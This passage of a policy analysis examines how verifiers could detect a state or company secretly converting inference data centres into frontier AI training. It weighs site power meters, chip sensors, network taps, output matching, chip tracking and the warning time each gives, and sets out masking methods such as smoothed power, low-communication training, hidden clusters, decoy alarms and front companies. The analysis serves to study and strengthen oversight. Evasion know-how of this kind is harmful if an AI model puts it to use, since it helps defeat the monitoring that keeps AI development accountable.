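| Chips to sample for a 99% chance of including one of them | 44 | 167 |
| Power swing at the training cadence | 30 MW | about 8 MW |
| Traffic to and from each group of generating chips | none of this kind | 1.1 GB/s in, text out |
| Traffic between groups of updating chips | 134 GB/s each way | similar |
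| Text generated at the site | falls | may not fall |
| Text sent to customers | falls | falls |

The chips that update the model still synchronise, so their power draw still rises and falls in a regular pattern. The swing would be only about twice the estimated fluctuation from the rest of the fleet, compared with eight times for conventional training. A meter on one building might detect it better than a meter on the whole site, because the updating chips need fast links, which gives the operator good reason to keep them together.

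The daily cycle would also weaken, as it does in conventional training. If every chip waited for the longest attempt to finish before starting the next round, power use would fall at the end of each round, perhaps every 20 minutes. Overlapping generation and updating, as Jaghouar and colleagues did, removes most of that dip.

Reinforcement learning makes network traffic harder to interpret. Sending out new weights takes about 800 times as much traffic as serving text, but less than a hundredth as much as exchanging gradients. It also looks like loading a model, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a verifier could excuse. But an honest operator has little reason to reload its models every 20 minutes, so a verifier that excused loading without limiting its frequency would miss one of the best signs of reinforcement learning.

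A strict bandwidth cap makes those updates much slower. At 1 megabyte a second, the 62 gigabytes in the volunteer experiment would take about 17 hours to reach each site, nearly 50 times as long as a round. Sending the 671-billion-weight model would take more than two weeks. The operator would have to use old weights, compress the updates or slow the run. Nobody has shown that a frontier model can learn well from attempts generated by weights 50 rounds old.

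Customers still lose capacity if the operator takes the chips from them. But the total number of tokens generated is no longer a reliable check, because the covert run generates tokens too. The verifier has to count the tokens that reach customers.

### A small hidden cluster

The operator could also move the chips that update the model to a secret site. The monitored chips would then only generate text. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers a developer that has 95% of its computing monitored and 5% hidden. He thinks the monitored part could generate attempts and the hidden part could train on them with little loss of efficiency.

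The chip-time calculation partly supports this. With 19 monitored chips for every hidden one, the hidden cluster could train on only about one attempt in seven. Clymer cites research suggesting that a model learns little from most attempts, and that results start to get worse when developers keep only one in 16. So one in seven would be enough if the operator could pick out the useful attempts.

For 100,000 generating chips, the hidden cluster would need about 5,300 chips and draw about 5 megawatts. That is half the size at which the satellite classifier described earlier became reliable. The cluster would still exceed the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

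But with a cluster this small, the generating and hidden chips together would take about 160 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twice as long as reinforcement learning would take with the best division of the 100,000 chips, and more than five times as long as conventional training. The operator would also have to move new weights into the monitored site and move the attempts out of it.

### An approved model that writes training data

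An operator can avoid sending out new weights by generating training data with a model it is allowed to run. The approved model writes solutions, explanations or conversations, and a hidden cluster trains another model on them. Every monitored chip is doing inference with approved weights, so a classifier that separates training from inference would not detect the scheme.

The data takes up little storage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use 10,000 tokens a second per chip as an approximate upper limit. At that rate, 1,000 chips could write 15 trillion tokens in about 17 days. At two bytes per token, that is 30 terabytes, which would fit on a few disks. Harder problems would need more chips, because the model might fail many times before it wrote anything useful.

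This does not remove the need for training chips. A hidden cluster of 5,300 chips would take about seven and a half years to complete the reference run. Generated data could make a smaller run more effective, but it is hard to say by how much. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) distinguishes the computing used to discover better ways of answering from the computing used to learn from them. If saved attempts are enough for the learning, the two parts could take place at different sites, months apart.

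### Matching outputs to customers' requests

A covert run needs outputs that no customer asked for. A verifier could look for them using the network taps and random checks that Cankaya proposes, if the operator also kept a list linking each recorded answer to a request. The verifier could then check whether the declared model gave the same answer to that request. A few dozen random checks would be enough if a tenth of the answers belonged to a covert run.

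This is a strong check for reinforcement learning because the weights change throughout the run, so the approved model would not reproduce the answers exactly. Jaghouar and colleagues used a related method to check that volunteers had used the right weights. Each volunteer's chips recorded traces of the calculation, which slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted computers could check the traces up to 100 times faster than the volunteers generated the text, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass.

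The same model can give slightly different results on different machines. If the verifier has to tolerate these mismatches, the operator may be able to pass off some unapproved outputs as ordinary errors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that a software emulator reproduced results exactly across several types of Nvidia chip when it had the right information about the original run. If this worked throughout a commercial service, the verifier could treat every mismatch as a reason to investigate.

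Rerunning requests to check that the answers match exactly does not expose an approved model that is writing training data, because that model did produce the answers. Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden work the hardest violation to detect. The verifier would have to establish that the requests came from real customers. It could check them against bills and network addresses, and ask a sample of consenting customers to confirm their use. A front company could still buy answers through the normal service and pass them to the hidden cluster, though it would need a plausible reason to buy so many.

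Companies like Anthropic also use their own models heavily, so a lot of the models' legitimate work is not for customers. An agreement would also have to limit internal use or require the operator to record its purpose. Otherwise, the operator could describe the covert run's outputs as software testing.

### Accounting for the chips and limiting what leaves the site

An operator might keep the attempts inside the building and never send them past the verifier's tap. The verifier would then need to compare the chip time available with the time that genuine requests required. Clymer thinks training would probably slow substantially if the verifier could do any one of three things:

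- account for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory
- erase the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights could not accumulate
- keep unapproved data below 0.01% of what leaves the site

He initially doubted that anyone could build these quickly, but later added that some versions were probably workable and that prototypes might appear within months. Frequent erasure looks the least practical, since Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes and wiping its disks takes hours.

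Physical barriers could support these checks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites divided into isolated sections, with one-way data links, and says that developers could build them with proven technology. RAND designed them to prevent model theft, but the same barriers could make it harder to move weights into a site or attempts out of it. Limiting only the volume of outgoing data would do little to stop generated text from leaving, since a service that answers customers has to send text out.

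A newer proposal would test whether the work at a site divides into separate pieces, as answers to customers do. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that no data centre could pass its tests while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to defeat them. If so, the tests would be a strong check on reinforcement learning inside one site. A site where an approved model only generates training data might still pass, because each answer is a separate piece of inference and the training happens elsewhere, in a hidden cluster that the verifier would still have to find.

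## How much warning the signs give together

A detector may recognise training within seconds, but a state still has to check the alarm and decide how to respond while the covert run continues. If the decision counts as a delay too, warning time becomes:

warning time = run length − (detection delay + confirmation delay + decision delay)

Simulations and laboratory tests give some idea of the detection delay. Nobody has measured the other two delays, because no verifier has had to confirm such an alarm and no government has had to act on one. All figures in the table are in days.

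| Observer | Detection | Confirmation (assumed) | Decision (assumed) | Warning time, 145-day run | Warning time, 36-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the site | 60 for the long run, 20 for the short one (assumed) | 30 | 14 | 41 | none |
| With a site meter | 1 (measured in simulation) | 14 | 14 | 116 | 7 |
| With access to the chips | 1 (seconds on a single chip, measured; a day for a fleet, assumed) | 7 | 14 | 123 | 14 |

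The outside observer's detection delay is shorter for the 36-day run because converting four tenths of the fleet would be harder to overlook. Both of that observer's figures could easily be too low. The public didn't learn of OpenAI's October restart until the company announced it 22 days later, and outsiders learned how Anthropic had divided its computing only months afterwards. Even if the figures are right, an outside observer wouldn't be ready to respond to the 36-day run until four weeks after it had ended.

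Access to the chips adds only a week of warning to what a site meter provides, and that week comes entirely from the assumption that better evidence is quicker to confirm. Once detection takes a day or less, making it faster hardly matters. How quickly the government decides matters much more. If it took 60 days instead of 14, the meter would give enough warning to act with 70 days of the long run left, but with none of the short one left, and an outside observer would have no warning of either.

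Smaller runs leave less time to respond. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a tenth of the fleet takes 29 days. The three delays with a site meter also total 29 days, so the model would be finished on the day the government decided what to do.

Masking can give the verifier more warning. An operator that varied its training steps to avoid detection by the meter would lengthen the two reference runs to about 280 and 70 days. If the meter still detected the training within a day, as it did in 87% of the simulated cases, the warning time would rise to 251 and 41 days.

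Signs of preparation could add more warning time than any sensor. If an outside observer noticed engineers being transferred or cables being rewired 30 days before the first training step, 131 days of the long run and 22 days of the short one would remain after the same delays for confirmation and decision. But an inspector who arrived that early would probably find nothing forbidden, since moving engineers and laying cable are lawful. Early signs may be more useful for getting inspectors ready, which would shorten the confirmation delay later.

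*AI Breakout Time* (2026), a forum post, proposes basing an agreement on the margin it is meant to guarantee. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The post suggests limiting models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI systems to gravely dangerous ones. The true margin might then still be a year if the estimate were badly wrong. The post allows that year for slow-moving institutions to react, whereas the table assumes 28 days for confirming and deciding with a meter.

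The reference fleet falls far short of this standard. The meter's delays total 29 days, so a run would have to last 394 days to leave a year after them. To make a run last that long, the operator could convert no more than about 37,000 of its million chips. Limiting how many chips an operator can connect for training would therefore add more warning time than improving the detector. According to the post, the margin shrinks as permitted models improve, because better models help researchers build the next ones.

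### The signs side by side

The signs differ in when they appear, how many ordinary events look like them and what an operator pays to mask them.

| Sign | When it appears | How specific it is | What masks it | Cost of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and transfers | weeks to months before the run | low: companies reorganise all the time | using the existing team | worse service, less experienced staff |
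| Report from an insider | any time after the decision | high once somebody confirms it | a small, closely watched team | slower work |
| Capacity withdrawn from customers | days before the run, then throughout | low: rising demand looks similar | taking research chips or new chips | research or growth given up |
| New cables and switches | weeks before the run, if at all | low, unless an agreement caps bandwidth | using halls with fast links | none, if the operator has such halls |
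| Heavy traffic between groups of chips | first training steps | high on a quiet link, untested in a busy commercial hall | low-communication training | wasted computation; about 13 times as long under a cap of 1 megabyte a second |
| Higher, flatter power use | first day | low: research and batch jobs do the same | filler work beforehand | about $10.5 million for a year |
| Training cadence at a site meter | first minutes | moderate: other regular work also sets it off | varying the steps, or smoothing power inside the chips | 93% more computing, or under 3% of performance |
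| Activity counters or current at the chips | seconds to minutes | fairly high for one chip, but errors add up over a fleet | mixing training with inference | 34–69% of training speed in tests with a current probe |
| Outputs no customer requested | first day of reinforcement learning | high if each answer has a matching request | approved models writing data for a hidden cluster | a hidden cluster and much slower training |

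The early signs are mostly vague, and the more specific ones appear only once training has begun. An insider's report can be both early and specific, but no one can count on getting one. The signs visible from outside are also the easiest to hide, sometimes by little more than choosing the right building or chips.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring a site at several levels (chip, cluster and building) forces an operator to hide from all of them at once, so the burdens of hiding add up. Suppose an operator varied its steps to evade the meter and also used a disguise that reduced the run's speed by 34% to evade the sensors at the chips. If the slowdowns multiplied, the 145-day run would take about 424 days.

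Hiding several signs does not always take more effort than hiding one, because a single method can hide several. An operator that takes chips from its own research leaves customers and power use almost unaffected. Low-communication training reduces network traffic and also makes the rhythm of power use harder to see at the site meter. A verifier should therefore prefer combinations of signs that no single easy method can hide, such as readings from sensors at the chips together with interviews of staff.

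### From a sign to a probability

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sites, or 1%, are converting, and that a sign such as a sudden shortage of computing capacity for customers appears at 60% of them and 10% of the others. The sign would appear at 60 converting sites and 990 others, so a site with the sign would have a 60 in 1,050 chance of converting, or about 6%.

If a second sign has the same rates and is independent of the first, 36 converting sites and 99 others would show both. The probability rises to about 27%. The calculation is shorter with odds, because each independent sign just multiplies them:

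odds = 1/99 × 6 × 6 = 36/99

A site meter can provide much stronger evidence. If it detects 87% of conversions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a conversion by 870 and raises the probability from 1% to about 90%. The next table also shows the results if conversions are ten times rarer.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
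| One outside sign | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Two independent outside signs | 36 | 27% | 3.5% |
| A meter alarm | 870 | 90% | 47% |
| A meter alarm and one outside sign | 5,220 | 98% | 84% |

The rates for the outside signs are invented, because nobody has counted how often such signs appear with and without a conversion. The meter's rates come from the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues and apply to an operator that varies its training steps. If the operator smoothed its power use inside the chips instead, the meter might detect training far less often. An alarm would still be informative, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that the site was not training.

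### False alarms across 500 sites

At 500 metered sites, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces half a false alarm on average, and a 39% chance of at least one. If five of the sites (1%) were converting, the verifier could also expect about four true alarms. A verifier could manage enough inspections to check all of these alarms.

But the 0.1% applies to a single test, and the verifier has to restart the test regularly because its running total tends to shrink during honest work. After several honest months, even an undisguised training run would need days to raise the total to the alarm level, and a well-disguised one would probably finish before reaching it. Each restart brings a new 0.1% risk of a false alarm. With daily restarts, 500 honest sites would produce about 180 false alarms a year. If five sites converted that year, the few true alarms would be easy to miss.

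Waiting for a second alarm the next day would solve most of this problem. If false alarms were independent from day to day, the 500 sites would produce a pair of false alarms on consecutive days about once every five years. A real run would normally set off the meter again, so the rule would delay the warning by only about a day.

The weak point is the assumption that false alarms are independent. If an honest site runs a bulk job with a regular rhythm, the alarm will return every day until the job ends. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real site could be more closely related than those in their simulation, and suggest setting the threshold from the site's own records. Those records must come from a time when the verifier knows the site was not training.

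The same problem affects the outside signs. A surge in demand can lead a company to ration its customers, use more electricity, buy network equipment and hire engineers, all in the same month. Suppose that in honest periods the second sign appears half the time when the first is present, instead of a tenth of the time. The second sign would then add almost nothing, and seeing both would raise the probability of a covert run from 1% to only about 7%, compared with 27% if the signs were independent.

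A verifier learns more from several signs when they have different innocent explanations than when one explanation covers them all. A surge in demand can explain both rationing and higher power use, but not a fall in the number of tokens sent to customers, or engineers giving inspectors conflicting accounts of their work.

### Three precedents for ambiguous warning

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed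 later that year did not ban underground tests.

A quota of inspections would cause similar trouble for an agreement on AI. Three inspections a year would be plenty if false alarms came once in five years, but even seven would be far too few if they came 180 times a year. The operator could also use up the quota by running harmless work that sets off the meter. Kimpson and colleagues leave such decoys out of their tests because they think an operator gains nothing by imitating the activity it wants to hide. But the operator may gain something if every false alarm uses up one of the verifier's few inspections.

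The Soviet warning programme RYaN shows what can happen when a state collects many weak signs. From 1981, the KGB told its officers abroad to watch for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The indicators included lights burning late in government offices, the movements of senior officials and activity at blood banks. A government planning a war might well work late and store blood, but governments also do both in peacetime. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them.

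Moscow could therefore mistake its own instructions for evidence. A verifier could make the same mistake if it rewards analysts for finding signs of conversion, or never checks how often the same signs appear at honest sites. Requiring analysts to record missing signs too would help. If a sign appears in 60% of conversions and 10% of ordinary periods, its absence lowers the probability of conversion from 1% to about 0.4%.

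The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a more disciplined approach. To guide its goals for detecting a diversion, it estimates how long a state would need to make weapon components from each kind of nuclear material. The goal is one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. But the agency estimates that a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form could make the components in seven to ten days, so the one-month goal does not guarantee a warning in time.

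A similar goal for AI would depend on the shortest run the agreement needs to catch. For the 36-day run, confirmation and decision take 28 days with a site meter, so detection must come within eight days to leave any warning time.

### Whether a large diversion can stay hidden

William Fithian and Wesley Holliday are two of the Berkeley professors proposing a "hardwired pause", which would replace training chips with inference-only ones. Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. This is close to the reference run on a tenth of the fleet. He thinks an operator would find it very hard to carry out a run of this size while pretending to use the chips for something else. He and Holliday made a similar argument in Mint, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, about runs well beyond the current frontier.

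The run's scale does help the verifier. A run this large needs dozens of people to keep a secret for months, and its chips have to do work that sensors usually recognised in tests. The verifier can also check a few hundred chips instead of all of them. If the verifier had working sensors at every large site, Fithian's argument would be convincing for ordinary synchronised training.

The argument is much weaker for outside observers, because a company like Anthropic could take the chips from its own research without any customer noticing. Under a real pause, most of this research would no longer have a lawful purpose, so the company would need another explanation for how it was using the chips. The argument is therefore stronger when the agreement permits less research.

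Fithian also told Nautilus that verification tools are still under development and will take time to become reliable. He counts on the size of the run to make up for this. But until the tools exist, verifiers would depend mainly on the outside signs, which have the longest delays and are the easiest to mask.

The amount of computation the run needs will also change. The column in Mint concedes that more efficient training algorithms could make a violation easier to hide. If the operator needed half as much computation, the 145-day run would take about 72 days, and warning time with a site meter would fall from 116 days to 43.

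### Whether coarse measurements are enough

Cankaya, who designed the low-trust system of network taps and random checks, thinks a verifier needs evidence about individual jobs. He thinks totals, such as the amount of training computation or the split between training and inference, are not enough to tell whether a state is keeping to an agreement.

The energy measurements support him. Even in the most favourable case that Kimpson and colleagues examined, a developer could complete the reference run in about 98 days without total energy use revealing it. An approved model that writes training data for a hidden cluster would not show up in the split between training and inference.

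The limitations of coarse measurements matter less when the verifier only needs a reason to investigate. Inspectors can use a power meter to decide where to look, even though its readings cannot prove that a site isn't running covert training. A simple meter also needs far less new technology than a complete record of every job, so a verifier that had to start soon would probably have to use coarse alarms first and add detailed checks as they became available.

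His objection is strongest for agreements that restrict more than the size of training runs. If states also banned certain kinds of AI research, the verifier could not use a meter or a classifier to distinguish permitted from forbidden inference, and would need to know what each job was for.

### Tracking chips and finding hidden sites

A verifier can only watch the chips it knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that checks on chip use do not cover training in a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding hidden sites. The supply chain is easier to watch because few companies can make the chips. They also expect distributed training to let many data centres work as one, so a state could avoid building a single conspicuous site.

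The evidence on satellite images mostly supports them, because a hidden cluster big enough to train a model on text generated elsewhere could still be too small for an automatic classifier to find reliably.

But the tracking has to be very accurate. If JPMorgan's estimate of 16.3 million AI chips shipped in 2026 is right, losing track of 1% would leave 163,000 unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could complete the reference run in about 89 days. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres as well as chips, and think this may have to include fairly small sites.

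Tracking chips also gives no direct warning of a conversion, because the converted chips stay in the building where the verifier expects them to be. But it makes the other signs easier to interpret. Once a verifier knows how many chips an operator has, it can ask what each group is doing and compare the answers with customers' use, network traffic and power draw.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings could reliably classify a chip's work against a determined state, though they thought temporary access to the operator's code might help. That access would give the verifier correctly labelled examples from the site itself. Later experiments have had better results on ordinary work than Scher and Thiergart expected, but disguises and unfamiliar software still cause errors. Labelled examples from each site would help more with unfamiliar software than with disguises.

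### Acting on an uncertain alarm

A 6% probability of a covert training run might justify asking the operator a question, and a 27% probability might justify visiting the site. Even at 90%, there is a one in ten chance that the accused state has done nothing wrong, so the verifier should consider both the probability and how easily it can reverse its response.

The easiest steps are to ask for an explanation and have the operator repeat the suspicious work under supervision. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can call for an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a state might refuse, but that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear agreements do. Ambiguous technical evidence would then lead to a clear finding on whether the state had violated the agreement.

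A temporary stop would save the most warning time. If the agreement let the verifier disconnect the suspected chips while it investigated, the run would be paused throughout the confirmation and decision delays. With a site meter, 35 days of the 36-day run, instead of seven, would remain when the government made its decision.

Each false alarm that idles 100,000 chips for two weeks costs an honest operator about $168 million in lost rent, at $5 per chip per hour. With 180 false alarms a year, the losses would come to about $30 billion. If the verifier waited for alarms on two consecutive days, and false alarms were independent from day to day, the losses would average about $31 million a year. The parties could cover that from a shared fund, but an agreement would not survive losses of $30 billion a year.

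*The Closing Window* (2026) describes harsher measures that states might take if they did not trust the monitoring at all. They could demand to see every job that runs on the chips, or each side could switch off its chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be simple to check, but it would also end the services that made permitting inference attractive.

States would benefit from settling these steps before the first alarm. War on the Rocks proposes that they agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, with a joint technical body to compare the records. Cankaya adds that the investigation must conclude whether each alarm came from a fault or from cheating. The checks deter much less if a state can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every fault as a violation. Baker and colleagues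 would require several parties to approve any enforcement, which protects against abuse but could lengthen the delay before a decision.

### What closer monitoring would expose

The records needed to check whether an alarm is real can also reveal a state's secrets, because the same cluster may serve customers, train permitted models and do military or intelligence work. War on the Rocks warns that an inspector could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites matter for national security. Even summary reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

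War on the Rocks traces this dilemma to work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side may also reveal the other side's weaknesses, which the first could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building, as they would in a converted data centre.

The fast current probes are more worrying than the once-a-second counters because they reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites studies in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals from chips, and others in which they reconstructed users' text from the way some models route their work internally. An operator would have good reason to refuse to give a rival state a continuous recording at 10 million readings a second.

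The verifier can limit what it learns by using slower readings, or by having a sealed device analyse the readings on site and send out only an alarm. War on the Rocks suggests that the operator should be able to check what such a system collected, kept and disclosed. This is still unproven against a hostile state. The operator must also trust that the device contains no hidden transmitter, and the verifier must trust that the operator has not altered it.

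A meter outside the building exposes much less, and in the estimates above it gave only a week less warning than sensors at the chips. States might therefore accept permanent meters and allow probes near the chips only after an alarm. Under this arrangement, an operator could avoid setting off the meter by smoothing its power use inside the chips. To catch such an operator, inspectors would also have to bring probes to randomly chosen racks when no alarm had sounded.
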